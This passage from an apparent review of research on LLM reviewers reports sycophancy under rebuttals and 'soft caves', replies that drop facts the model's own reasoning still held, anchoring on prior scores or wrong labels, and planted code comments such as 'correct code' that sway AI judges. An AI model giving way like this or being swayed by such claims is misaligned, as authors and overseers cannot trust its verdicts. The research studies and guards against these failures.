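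For DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, the flat assertion did better than the side-by-side judgment. GPT-4.1 corrected 82.1% of its wrong answers when a user asserted the right one, a difference of 35.5 points, compared with 26.3 points side by side. The assertion has a poor average across all the models mainly because the Llama models accepted nearly every assertion, right or wrong.

But these differences assume that the model starts out wrong about half the time. Suppose instead that a share *p* of its first verdicts are right, and that every one of them draws a challenge. Its accuracy stays the same when the losses equal the gains:

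*p* · *F*_c = (1 − *p*) · *F*_i, so *p* = *F*_i / (*F*_i + *F*_c)

For GPT-4.1, this break-even point is 64% with the flat assertion and 75% side by side. If the model were right 80% of the time, the assertions would lower its accuracy by about 21 points and the side-by-side judgments would lower it by about 3. The recommendation therefore still makes sense for a reviewer that is usually right. Real authors don't object at random, though, and if they mostly contest wrong verdicts, the mix of right and wrong verdicts is closer to the experiment's, or better.

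The percentages don't carry over to draft review. A grade can move by half a mark, while a multiple-choice answer either changes or stays the same, and the models were defending their own answers rather than comments on someone else's work. The contrast between the two settings is more likely to carry over, because many criticisms in a review are also either true or false, such as "Step 4 does not follow from step 3", and a developer can give the model the author's reply either as the next message in a chat or as one side of a dispute to judge afresh.

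### Giving way and justified revision

A test that counts only verdict changes would give a perfect score to a reviewer that never changed a verdict. This reviewer's *F*_c would be zero, which is good, but its *F*_i would also be zero, so every sound draft it had wrongly failed would stay failed, however good the author's explanation.

SycEval, the test of factual rebuttals mentioned earlier, uses rebuttals of four strengths against answers to maths and medical questions, from plain contradiction to an argument with an invented citation. A progressive change goes from a wrong answer to a right one, a regressive change goes from right to wrong, and both count towards the overall sycophancy rate. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI reviews science*, cite that rate as 58.19% and the regressive part as 14.66%, so about three quarters of the recorded sycophancy was wrong answers becoming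 right.

There is some reason to count progressive changes, in which the model switches to the right answer, as sycophancy. If the user contradicts the model without giving evidence, the model may be deferring to a user who happens to be correct, in which case it would also defer to a mistaken one. But if the rebuttal contains a good argument, the model ought to change its answer.

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for sycophancy over several turns, uses two rules to separate sycophancy from justified changes of position. A model should not abandon a supported position because of insistence, distress or status alone, but it should change its position when new facts or reasoning warrant it. To show why this distinction matters, Pulipaka and colleagues re-ran 400 SycEval samples with a recent model, GPT-5.6 Luna. As in the original test, GPT-4o graded the answers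 before and after each rebuttal. At the strongest level of rebuttal, it recorded a change in correctness in 93 of the 400 cases, 46 from wrong to right (progressive) and 47 from right to wrong (regressive).

The team then gave the same Luna answers to a newer grader, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which recorded only 40 changes. The two graders agreed on 29 cases, so more than half of the apparent sycophancy depended on which model graded the answers. A sycophancy rate from an older grader may partly measure that grader's mistakes.

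The judge the team built for FIGS, a different model that reads the whole exchange, cleared 56 of GPT-4o's 93 cases and 20 of Gemini's 40. The researchers read the 20 cleared Gemini cases themselves. In nine, Luna had corrected a wrong answer after the challenge. In the other eleven, it had kept a right answer, but Gemini had marked the reply wrong because its wording or format differed from the reference. Seven of these eleven replies opened with a small concession, such as agreeing that the user was partly right, before rejecting the user's claims.

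Luna seems to have given up a right answer under the strongest rebuttal in about eight of 400 cases, far fewer than the original method suggests. Gemini recorded 19 regressive changes, but eleven of them were the wrongly marked replies. Pulipaka and colleagues describe the 20 cases on which Gemini and their judge agreed as right answers that Luna had changed, which is inconsistent with their own counts. The estimate of eight relies on their judge, which agrees with human raters only moderately well on new cases (a weighted kappa of 0.63), and on a hand check of 20 cases.

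FIGS also tests eight newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations where a simulated user sends five messages and may press harder as the conversation goes on. With an ordinary prompt, the models gave way to pressure without new evidence in 14% to 46% of the 390 conversations that tested sycophancy. A prompt that told them to put accuracy first reduced the average from 33% to 5%.

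The accuracy prompt did not appear to make models stubborn. In about 55 of the benchmark's conversations, the user produces evidence that should change the model's answer, and the judge never found a model refusing to update, with or without the prompt. With the prompt, however, Gemini 3.8 Flash failed to respond properly to what users had shared about themselves in 41.8% of the conversations that tested this, up from 5.5% without it. In a grading system this would make the comments colder, which matters to students but need not lower their marks. The conversations concern everyday subjects such as work, health and family, so a developer would need to repeat the test with real drafts and grades.

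### Criticism that fades without being withdrawn

A reviewer can also drop a criticism without saying that it was mistaken, by writing less about the fault in each successive reply until it stops mentioning it. Tests that check only for an explicit reversal will miss this.

Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, measured how models respond when a user keeps defending a false belief, such as the belief that traffic lights detect cars by weight. One model played a sincere but mistaken user, who asked a question and then objected up to 24 times, with a new argument each time. A judge scored each reply from 4 (the tested model states the correct fact and rejects the false belief) to 0 (it asserts the false belief as true). A score of 0 counted as a collapse and ended the conversation.

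The researchers use the term "soft cave" for a reply that scores 1 or lower and no longer contains the correct fact. Such a reply may apologise, accept the user's framing and move on, without endorsing the false belief. The four commercial models in the study completed 72 conversations about false beliefs without collapsing, but 53 of these contained at least one soft cave. Claude Sonnet 5 had soft caves in 21 of its 26 conversations, and GPT-5.6 Terra in 21 of 35.

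The four models also collapsed outright in 25% to 51% of conversations about false beliefs by the fifth reply, and in 65% to 97% by the 25th. These figures include a few cases in which the model never stated the correct fact. A single objection from an author is therefore a much easier test than repeated objections.

The count of soft caves may include replies that left out the fact only because the model had already stated it several times, since the judge saw only the current exchange. Requiring a low score reduces this risk, because the reply must also mostly validate the user. But a person checked only the verdicts on collapse, agreeing with the judge on 88 of 100 replies. Some models also returned to the correct position after a soft cave.

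Tang and colleagues examined the written reasoning that some models produce before they reply, and found that it often contained the correct fact even when the model gave in to a false belief. This happened in 83% of such cases for Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and in 50% for Claude Sonnet 5. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreement as a lie and planned a correction, but the reply left it out.

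The kind of objection also mattered. On false beliefs, the score fell after 80.3% of messages in which the user claimed to feel hurt or dismissed, but after 24.5% of plain disagreements. The simulated user chose when to use each tactic, so the comparison wasn't controlled. Still, a student asking for a regrade may naturally express distress at a low mark, and that distress has no bearing on whether the mark was right.

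The model's last reply after a long discussion with the author is a poor record of the review. If the model is asked for a final grade at that point, it may consider only the faults still being discussed. It would be safer to save the list of faults from the first review and let the model remove a fault only if it states what new information answers it.

### Author rebuttals and regrade requests

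Wang and colleagues directly tested the effect of author rebuttals, using 100 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference. They took 25 papers from each of four outcomes, from rejection to the most prestigious form of acceptance. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.1 reviewed each paper and scored it from 0 to 10. The models then received a confident, program-generated rebuttal of their criticisms that offered no new evidence.

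Scores rose by an average of 0.42 points with Gemini 2.5 and 0.65 with GPT-5.1. Across both models, 81% of papers got a higher score and none got a lower one. The rise was about as large for the best papers as for the rejected ones.

A half-point rise is small on this scale, but it can decide the outcome for a borderline paper. The consistency of the effect is more striking, because a merely noisy reviewer would also lower some scores. However, the design compares scores with those given before the rebuttal, so it doesn't show how they would have changed if the models had simply reconsidered their reviews. The results also include no rebuttals with good evidence. If sound rebuttals raised scores by two points, the models would at least be distinguishing good arguments from bad ones, whereas a half-point rise would mean they were responding to being contradicted.

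Ordinary peer review provides only a rough comparison, because the papers and scales differ and the authors there could offer real evidence. In *From peer review nuances to best practices* (2026), reviewers changed the overall score in 29.7% of reviews after the authors' rebuttal, mostly by half a point. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) found that rebuttals with evidence-backed clarifications were more likely to raise scores than vague defences. The models' scores usually changed by a similar amount, but the models raised them far more often, and did so after the kind of rebuttal that tends to be less effective in ordinary peer review.

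In *ReviewerToo*, Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues (2025) compared accept-or-reject decisions with and without a rebuttal on 1,963 ICLR submissions. The reviewers were copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with different instructions about what to value. Another model wrote the rebuttals, which had to cite the reviewers' claims or the literature and could promise changes such as extra experiments. These rebuttals therefore had more substance than those in the test by Wang and colleagues.

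The reviewers agreed less with the conference's decisions after the rebuttals. The F1 score, which reflects both false acceptances and false rejections and is 100 for perfect agreement, fell from 70.7 to 60.4 for the reviewer that stressed experimental rigour and from 71.9 to 63.6 for the one that stressed theory. For both, false acceptances rose and false rejections fell. The published error rates are too high to be consistent with these F1 scores, so only the direction of change in those rates is usable.

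That direction is consistent with a more lenient criterion, and the lower F1 scores suggest that the leniency did more harm than good. Some sound papers benefited because the rebuttal reversed an unjustified rejection. Sahu and colleagues only tentatively attribute the result to sycophancy. A reviewer may also have given credit for promised experiments that nobody had run, which would be a mistake about evidence rather than sycophancy. A later section covers how models grade papers that have actually been revised.

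Regrade requests from students show why this discussion should also cover harsh grading. *Integrating LLMs for Grading and Appeal Resolution in Computer Science Education* (2025) describes courses in which students submitted 185 appeals after about 850 papers were graded. Language models helped review the appeals, and 137 of them (74%) led to a changed grade. The average grade among students who appealed rose from 21.59 to 34.37, an average gain of about 17 points for each grade that changed.

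Several students cited problems such as zero marks for partly correct work, mix-ups between C++ and Java syntax, and minor logic flaws. The adjustments were meant to better reflect students' understanding and effort, so a changed grade doesn't prove that the first one was an error. If most of the complaints were justified, a reviewer that never changed its grades would have left many students with marks they didn't deserve. But a reviewer that changed the grade whenever a student complained would produce much the same figures. To test whether the complaints were justified, trained markers could regrade the appealed papers without seeing the complaints or the earlier marks. They would also need to regrade a sample of papers from students who did not appeal, because the appeal statistics leave out students who accept unfair marks.

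## Grades pulled towards an earlier score

An earlier verdict can influence a reviewer model even when no author is arguing about it. Systems that send drafts back for repair often keep a record of each draft, including its number of attempts and last score. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested whether including that record in the reviewer's prompt changes the next grade.

### A record of a failed attempt

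The test used answers to 20 tasks, five each in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. GPT-5.2 wrote the answers, with instructions to make them "competent but not exceptional", and the researchers replaced any that were uniformly excellent or poor. Eight other models then graded the answers from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4.0. Each model graded each answer in three conditions:

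- No record: the prompt contained only the task, the answer and the rubric.
- Revision note: the prompt added that the answer was a revision.
- Full record: the prompt called the answer a revision and gave an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a prior score.

The researchers drew each prior score at random between 0 and 3.99, although the prompt presented it as a real earlier grade. All the prior scores were below the pass mark because the study imitates a system in which only failing drafts are resubmitted. Of the 192,000 attempted gradings, 185,271 produced a usable score.

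The table shows how the full record changed the average grade and the share of gradings that reached the pass mark, compared with no record.

| Model | Change in grade | 95% interval | Change in acceptances (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 |
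| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to +0.038 | +4.2 |

The intervals reflect how much each result depends on the choice of tasks, because grading the same text repeatedly doesn't show how results vary across texts. Claude 4.5 Sonnet has the widest interval, so its reaction must have varied a lot from task to task. The changes in acceptances for the two larger Llama models could be due to chance.

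DeepSeek-R1's grades fell further than Qwen2.5-7B's, but it lost only half as many acceptances. A small drop in the grade changes the decision only for an answer that was just above the pass mark of 4.0, so the same bias changes more decisions in a system where many drafts are close to the pass mark.

The record had little effect on code review, where grades changed by an average of −0.047 across all eight models, compared with −0.282 for creative writing, −0.322 for summarisation and −0.338 for factual questions. Grades fell the most for factual questions even though a reviewer can check those answers too, so being able to check the answer doesn't by itself explain the small effect on code review. With only five tasks of each kind, the difference may partly reflect which tasks the researchers chose.

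These answers have no reference grades, so the figures show bias but not whether the grades were too harsh or too generous. GPT-4.1 gave one creative-writing piece a perfect 5.00 when there was no record, which seems generous for a text that was meant to be unexceptional, so a lower grade may have been more accurate. But since the record contained no information about quality, any gain in accuracy would be luck, and the same record would lower the grade of a piece that deserved its 5.

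### Is it really anchoring?

A low prior score could lower the new grade in two ways. If the model is anchoring on the number, a prior score of 1.0 should lower the grade more than one of 3.9. If it is responding only to the fact of an earlier failure, the grade should fall by about the same amount whatever the number was.

Kapetanovic and colleagues looked more closely at two answers, using GPT-4.1 with randomness turned off and prior scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9. One of them, a summary, passed with an average of 4.245 when the model saw no record, but failed with an average of 3.817 when it saw the full record.

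In this case, each extra point in the prior score raised the new grade by 0.267 on average. If the relation is linear, a prior score of 1.0 leads to a grade of about 3.4 and a prior score of 3.9 leads to about 4.2, so the same text would pass or fail depending on a random number. The result is also close to the average of 3.77 that a reviewer would have given by weighting the prior score at 27% and its own unaided grade at 73%.

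The average grade of the other answer, the creative-writing piece, fell from 5.00 to 4.80 with the revision note and to 4.36 with the full record. The researchers also examined GPT-4.1's probabilities for the first digit of the score. With no record, the probability of a 5 was 93%. With the full record, the probability of a 4 was almost 100% and hardly depended on the prior score. They describe this as a threshold-like pattern, in which the presence of the record matters much more than the number in it. This would fit a model that treats the record as a sign that the answer failed before.

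However, the first digit is a coarse measure, because every score from 4.0 to 4.9 begins with a 4. If GPT-4.1 had given the prior score a 27% weight here too, its grades would have ranged from about 3.9 to 4.7 and averaged 4.33, close to the actual 4.36. Only the lowest prior score would have changed the first digit, by pulling the grade just below 4. The creative-writing result is therefore weaker evidence against anchoring than it appears.

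Better evidence for the "failed before" explanation comes from a version of the summarisation test where the prompt told GPT-4.1 to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata. The grade then no longer varied with the prior score (the slope was −0.007), but the record still lowered the grade from 4.500 to 4.043, a drop that the size of the prior score can't explain. Both explanations may be partly right, and how much each contributes may depend on the task and the prompt.

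Human reviewers also give work lower scores after hearing that it was rejected, even when they see no earlier score. In *Prior and Prejudice* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020), 133 novice reviewers, mostly graduate students, assessed 19 machine-learning papers. About half saw a checklist on the first page stating that a leading conference had rejected the paper. Their scores were 0.78 points lower on a 10-point scale than those of reviewers who read the same papers without that statement. Stelmakh and colleagues mention anchoring, deference to the earlier reviewers and confirmation bias as possible explanations, but their experiment wasn't designed to distinguish between them.

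Two further prompts would help separate the explanations for reviewer models. One would include the same low number where it obviously has nothing to do with the draft. If the grade still falls, the number itself has an effect. The other would say, without giving a score, that the draft failed last time. If the grade falls by as much as it does with a score, the news of failure is enough to cause the drop. Kapetanovic and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run the irrelevant-number test, and that the full record differs from the revision note in more than the prior score.

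They did not test prior scores above the pass mark either, so the experiment could show prior scores lowering grades but not raising them. A score of 4.8 from an earlier round might raise the next grade, which would matter in systems that re-check approved work.

The upper limit of the scale can't account for the whole effect. Grades near the top have more room to fall than to rise, so any disturbance would look like harshness. The researchers therefore checked 60 combinations of model and task in which the grade with no record was between 3.0 and 4.5. The full record lowered the grade in 50 of them, and the average change was −0.227.

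### High and irrelevant numbers in estimation

Researchers have tested high numbers and irrelevant numbers mostly with factual estimates. Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, found that high and low hints consistently moved the answers of stronger models in the direction of the hint. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested 11 models with a two-step method from psychology. The model first says whether a quantity, such as the number of fjords in Norway, is higher or lower than a given figure, and then estimates it. Half the runs use a high figure and half a low one. The anchoring index compares the gap between the typical estimates with the gap between the figures:

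*A* = |median estimate after high anchor − median estimate after low anchor| / |high anchor − low anchor|

An index of 0 means the figure made no difference, and 1 means the estimates moved as far as the figures did. People usually score about 0.4 to 0.6. GPT-4o scored 0.34 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.28, while some small models scored above 0.6. Every run included either a high or a low figure, so the index doesn't show how much of the gap in the estimates came from each.

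Huang and colleagues also put a sentence such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" before an unrelated question about the weight of a pelican. This noticeably changed the answers to 5% of questions for Qwen3-235B, 13% for GPT-4o and 15% for DeepSeek-R1, but 68% for Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model. The measure counts changes in either direction, so it doesn't show that the answers moved towards the number.

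Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, used a more precise comparison. They put a sentence about a slot machine, which included a number, before each of 100 multiple-choice estimation questions, and compared the results with those from a copy that replaced the number with a string of Xs of the same length. In all four models, low numbers moved the estimates down and high numbers moved them up. In the version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to follow instructions, low numbers lowered the average estimate by 14% of the range of options, and high numbers raised it by 20%. The shifts were 6% and 2% for Llama-3.1-8B, which also barely reacted to the record in the grading experiment.

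Even an irrelevant number can therefore pull a model's answer up or down. It is reasonable to suspect that a high earlier score would inflate a grade, but these results can't establish that, because a model estimating an unfamiliar quantity has little else to go on, while a reviewer can read the draft.

### Examples that carry a score

A grading prompt often includes a scored example to show the reviewer what a certain grade looks like. The score belongs to another piece of work, but it may still act as an anchor. Li, Dou and colleagues (*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025) became interested in the problem after they added an example of a 4-point response to a prompt for grading a financial assistant and saw the scores of unrelated responses shift.

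The researchers tested five reviewer models on two collections of answers that people had already scored from 1 to 5. For each question, the prompt included a reference answer with a score attached. When that score was between 1 and 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen3 models tended to give the answer under review a similar score. This is closer to anchoring than to simple comparison, which one would expect to have the opposite effect because a mediocre answer looks better next to a bad one.

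Li and colleagues found that adding a reference answer with full marks to the prompt changed 35% to 49% of the scores, but the new scores agreed better with the human ones. The reference also did not draw a disproportionate number of scores towards 5. Part of the change was probably instability in the scoring, because reordering the rubric or replacing its numerals changed 16% to 46% of scores on the same collections.

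Agreement probably improved because a full-mark answer shows the reviewer what a good answer contains. In another study, *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) gave reviewer models answers that were known to be correct. The models rated them 4 or 5 out of 5 in 97.5% of cases when the prompt included the correct answer, but in only 73.3% when it did not. Removing every reference to avoid anchoring could therefore increase false rejections.

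Scored examples can also correct how harshly a reviewer grades without making it better at telling strong work from weak. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent* tested this on 55 physics essays.

The 2026 study found that models marked the essays too low when they had only the mark scheme. Adding marked examples cut the average error of a committee of models from 12.86 marks to 3.16. But the committee's ranking of the essays had almost no correlation with the human ranking (0.034). A marker who gave every essay a typical mark could produce much the same result. The human marks were also unreliable for ranking these essays, so the models had no reliable ranking to match.

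### Wrong labels on real messages

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested earlier verdicts on work with known answers, using 441 messages that people had labelled as compliant, drifting or prohibited. The messages came from a system that checks whether messaging campaigns follow the rules. An older model, Llama-3-8B, had labelled 219 of them correctly and 222 incorrectly. GPT-4.1 then reviewed all 441.

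For the 222 errors, the full record contained the older model's wrong label. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when given no record, 23.0% when given the revision note and 11.3% when given the full record. Telling the model that this was a second look made little difference here, unlike in the creative-writing test. Most of the drop came from something found only in the full record, most likely the wrong label.

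For the 219 messages that the older model had labelled correctly, the researchers picked a wrong label at random and put it in the record. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. On 17 (10.2%) of the 167 messages it had judged correctly with no record, it switched to the wrong label shown.

None of those 219 messages was compliant, so a reviewer that followed a record marked "compliant" would approve a bad message. An earlier verdict can therefore make a reviewer too lenient as well as too harsh, although the published totals don't show how many of the 17 errors were too lenient. "Anchoring" is a loose name for this result, because a model can't adjust from a label as it could from a number. Deference to the earlier verdict and confirmation bias are equally plausible explanations.

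### Reasoning, warnings and removing the record

The team tried two changes to the prompt. One required GPT-4.1 to analyse each criterion separately before scoring. The other added the warning to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata. The table gives the results for the summarisation piece and for the 219 messages with a random wrong label.

| | Ordinary prompt | Step-by-step analysis | Warning |
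|---|---|---|---|
| Grade with no record | 4.245 | 4.458 | 4.500 |
| Grade with full record | 3.817 | 3.825 | 4.043 |
| Change in grade | −0.429 | −0.633 | −0.457 |
| Message accuracy with no record | 76.3% | 68.0% | 74.4% |
| Message accuracy with wrong label | 68.5% | 62.6% | 74.4% |
| Correct judgments switched to the label shown | 10.2% | 13.4% | 4.3% |

Step-by-step analysis made the bias in the grade worse. With it, each extra point in the prior score also raised the grade by 0.506 points, up from 0.267. A model that has already read the prior score may use it in its reasoning, so writing more before grading doesn't guarantee a more independent grade.

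The warning appeared to solve the problem for the messages, but it did not reduce the bias in the summarisation grade. It raised the text's average grade with the full record to 4.043, which was a pass, but it also raised the grade with no record, and the gap between the two was slightly larger than before.

With either step-by-step analysis or the warning, GPT-4.1 corrected 22.5% of the older model's errors when the record showed the wrong label, twice the rate with the ordinary prompt. But it also corrected more when there was no record (36.9% with the analysis and 29.7% with the warning), so the wrong label still made it correct fewer errors.

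Reasoning seemed to help more in the estimation experiments. The two reasoning models that Huang and colleagues tested had the lowest overall rates of anchoring, at 22% and 25% of questions. Asking two smaller models to think carefully did not help. A prompt that made the model set its own standard before answering reduced the rate from 34.7% to 24.7% for Llama-3.1-8B, but left Qwen2.5-7B at about 40%. In grading, DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, still lowered its grades by 0.27 points when it saw the full record.

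Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving the record out wherever the workflow allows. They did not test this in a working system, but their condition with no record shows what grades the same reviewer gives without it. It is unclear what the reviewer would lose without the history, which it might need to check whether the author has fixed earlier faults or to avoid contradicting its last request. A developer could keep the list of faults and drop the score, but that list describes the draft and may cause a bias of its own, as a later section explains.

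### When an earlier score is evidence

Unlike the random scores in the experiment, a real earlier score is evidence about the draft, and a formula shows how much it should count. Suppose the reviewer's unaided grade is *m*, the earlier score is *s*, and their errors are independent, centred on zero and have standard deviations σ_m and σ_s. The most accurate weighted average is

(1 − *w*)*m* + *w* · *s*, where *w* = σ_m² / (σ_m² + σ_s²)

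If the two grades are equally reliable, each should count for half. A random score should get no weight, but GPT-4.1 could not know that the scores in the experiment were random. Its grades were not independent of those scores, but this doesn't necessarily mean it reasoned poorly from what the prompt told it.

This objection matters because the older model was about as reliable as GPT-4.1 on the 441 messages. The older model labelled 219 correctly, and GPT-4.1 with no record labelled about 215 correctly. The older model's label therefore deserved considerable weight. The experiment showed GPT-4.1 only wrong labels, so it could measure the harm from following them but not the benefit of following correct ones.

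In practice, the record would contain the older model's actual label, right or wrong. When GPT-4.1 saw the wrong labels, it corrected about 23 fewer of the older model's errors. On its own, GPT-4.1 mislabelled 52 of the 219 messages that the older model had labelled correctly. If seeing the right label had prevented more than 23 of those errors, showing the record would have improved accuracy overall.

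A score given before a revision is much weaker evidence, because it describes a different text. If the author has fixed the main fault, the old score will also tend to be too low. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people stay too close to such a score. Some of the 108 researchers in the trial first reviewed a paper in which an animated chart had frozen, making the result look much weaker. They could revise their scores after learning of the technical error and seeing the full chart. Their revised scores did not differ significantly from those of reviewers who had seen the correct version from the start.

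That result is encouraging, but Liu and colleagues deliberately made the fault look like a technical error so that reviewers would have no reason to penalise the author. When a draft fails and comes back, the author usually has made a mistake. People also respond differently to other reviewers' scores. Stelmakh and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 47% of grant reviewers changed their scores after seeing invented scores attributed to other reviewers, almost always towards those scores.

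Even an accurate score can do harm if the system counts it twice. Suppose a first reviewer gives a draft 3.0 and a second would independently give it 4.5, for an average of 3.75. If the second reviewer sees the first score and gives it a weight of 27%, its grade drops to 4.1 and the average to 3.55. The system then treats the smaller gap as evidence that the reviewers agree, although the second has partly copied the first. The problem is worse if the same model gave both grades, because it may have made the same mistake twice.

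It is safer to have the second reviewer grade the draft without seeing the first score, and then combine the two scores by a fixed rule, with weights based on how accurate each reviewer has been on similar work. The first score still counts as evidence, but the developer decides how much. Subtracting a standard correction from grades given with the first score visible would be less reliable, because models can react in opposite directions, as Guerra and colleagues found when they had six models rate identical answers with and without other agents' responses in view.

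## Reviews that accept the drafter's account of the draft

A reviewer learns from an earlier score only how good someone thought the draft was. Reviewers often also receive an account of what the draft contains or does, which can affect what they look for. This account can range from a hint in the wording of the question to the whole conversation in which a model wrote the draft.

### Questions that suggest an answer

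A reviewer that answers yes to "Is this answer truthful?" should answer no to "Is this answer not truthful?" In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models pairs of questions like these. The models judged the truthfulness of 1,000 answers, the toxicity of 1,000 texts, the grammar of 1,000 sentences, and whether 300 responses gave concrete help with a prohibited goal.

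Suppose a model says yes to both forms for a share *p*_yes of the items and no to both for a share *p*_no. Its inconsistency is the sum of the two shares. Its lean is the difference between its overall rate of yes answers and one half:

inconsistency = *p*_yes + *p*_no

lean = (*p*_yes − *p*_no) / 2

The table gives the results for seven of the models. A positive lean means the model tends to agree with whatever suggestion the question contains.

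| Model | Inconsistency on truthfulness | Average inconsistency, four tasks | Lean (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 6.1% | 5.7% | −0.8 |
| GPT-5 | 5.6% | 5.8% | −1.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 9.3% | 7.0% | +2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 8.5% | 7.6% | −0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% | 7.9% | +2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7% | 23.7% | +2.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 84.7% | 59.5% | −18.2 |

Tossing a coin would give an inconsistency of 50%, and always saying no would give 100%. Qwen 2.5 3B often said no. Randomness explains little of GPT-5-mini's inconsistency, because its verdicts differed on only 0.8% of items when it judged each one three times with the same prompt.

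A lean toward yes or no affects how strict a reviewer is. The published rates imply that Llama 3.3 70B said yes to both forms for about 6.6% of items and no to both for about 1.8%. GPT-5 said yes to both for about 1.0% and no to both for about 3.7%. Asking "Is this correct?" instead of "Is this incorrect?" would therefore tend to make the Llama model more lenient and GPT-5 harsher.

GPT-5's explanations sometimes changed to suit the question. In one case, it was asked about a response to a request for a video game that glorified violence against civilians. When asked whether the response gave concrete guidance, GPT-5 said yes and listed specific design elements. When asked whether the response avoided concrete guidance, it also said yes and called the same text generic. In another case it said no both times, again for contradictory reasons, so it wasn't simply agreeing with the question.

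*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) raises the objection that different answers to two paraphrases aren't a failure if a reader could legitimately understand the paraphrases differently. For example, a half-true answer might seem neither "truthful" nor "not truthful". This could excuse some cases where a model answered no to both, but it hardly justifies calling a text both toxic and non-toxic.

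Nobody in this experiment expressed a wish, so sycophancy is an unlikely explanation. *FramingQA* (2026) distinguishes between yielding to social pressure and reasoning from a false assumption in the question. Telling the model not to flatter the author may do little about such an assumption.

A list of faults from an earlier round can contain assumptions too. "Has the author added the missing citation?" assumes that a citation was missing, and a reviewer with such a list may check only the faults on it. It would be safer for the reviewer to assess the new draft before going through the old list. For yes-or-no checks, a developer can also ask each question and its opposite, and have a person look at the items that get the same answer to both, though this won't catch a reviewer that is consistently wrong.

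### Comments that vouch for a program

Authors can also put claims about a draft in the draft itself. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such claims using 200 beginner contest problems in each of five programming languages. Each problem had one correct and one incorrect human-written solution. The researchers removed all comments from the solutions, then made changes that did not affect the program's behaviour, such as adding the comment "correct code". Six models judged whether each program was correct, given only the problem description and the code.

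The table shows results for two of the models on Python programs. The criterion, *c*, is calculated from the published rates with the earlier formula, and is positive for lenient reviews and negative for harsh ones.

| Change to the program | GPT-4o: correct programs accepted | GPT-4o: incorrect programs rejected | GPT-4o: *c* | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: correct programs accepted | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: incorrect programs rejected | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: *c* |
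|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 63.1% | +0.34 | 64.2% | 80.7% | −0.25 |
| Comment "correct code" | 92.2% | 51.0% | +0.70 | 82.8% | 65.3% | +0.28 |
| Comment that the author is an expert | 84.6% | 60.8% | +0.37 | 63.2% | 81.3% | −0.28 |
| Comment that the author is a beginner | 79.6% | 71.0% | +0.14 | 53.2% | 86.8% | −0.52 |
| Comments describing a different task | 60.5% | 82.5% | −0.33 | 48.7% | 85.5% | −0.55 |
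| Random variable names | 87.3% | 55.4% | +0.50 | 73.0% | 69.0% | +0.06 |
| Added function that the program never uses | 77.7% | 67.2% | +0.16 | 60.7% | 80.2% | −0.29 |

The unsupported comment "correct code" made both models more lenient. It raised the share of incorrect programs that GPT-4o passed from 37% to 49%. The effect was larger for Llama-3.1-70B, whose acceptance rate for correct Python programs rose from 49.0% to 83.3%, while its rejection rate for incorrect ones fell from 83.5% to 58.1%.

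Comments could also make a reviewer too harsh. When the comments described a different task, GPT-4o rejected about 40% of correct Python programs, up from 15%. A comment such as "I'm new to coding" lowered verdicts in 95% of comparisons across all models and languages, so working programs with such comments were more likely to be rejected.

A reviewer could reasonably ask the author to correct a comment that describes the wrong task, but the models had to decide only whether the program solved the problem, and it still did.

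The changes mainly moved the criterion and had much less effect on discrimination (d′), which stayed between 1.20 and 1.44 for GPT-4o and between 1.03 and 1.34 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

As a result, an empty claim can raise a reviewer's accuracy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too harsh without the "correct code" comment, which offset some of that harshness and raised its accuracy on Python from about 72% to 74%. For GPT-4o, the comment raised the acceptance of correct programs by 7.5 points and of incorrect ones by 12.1 points, so it would improve overall accuracy if more than about 62% of the submitted programs were correct. A developer who sees accuracy rise after including authors' notes can't conclude that the notes gave the reviewer any useful information.

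A reviewer can check a claim about a program by testing the program, so Moon and colleagues prompted Gemini 2.0 Flash to write test cases for the Python programs and judge the programs against them. With this prompt, comments describing the wrong task lowered the acceptance of correct programs by 3.3 points, down from 10.8. The comment "correct code" still raised it by 8.1 points, almost as much as before. When there were no comments, the new prompt reduced the acceptance of correct programs from 79.7% to 63.8%.

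These models are from 2024 and early 2025. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos et al., 2026) later tested six models, including newer ones, and found that telling reviewers that code had no flaws lowered detection in all six, although the 6.9-point drop for Claude Opus 4.5 was not statistically significant.

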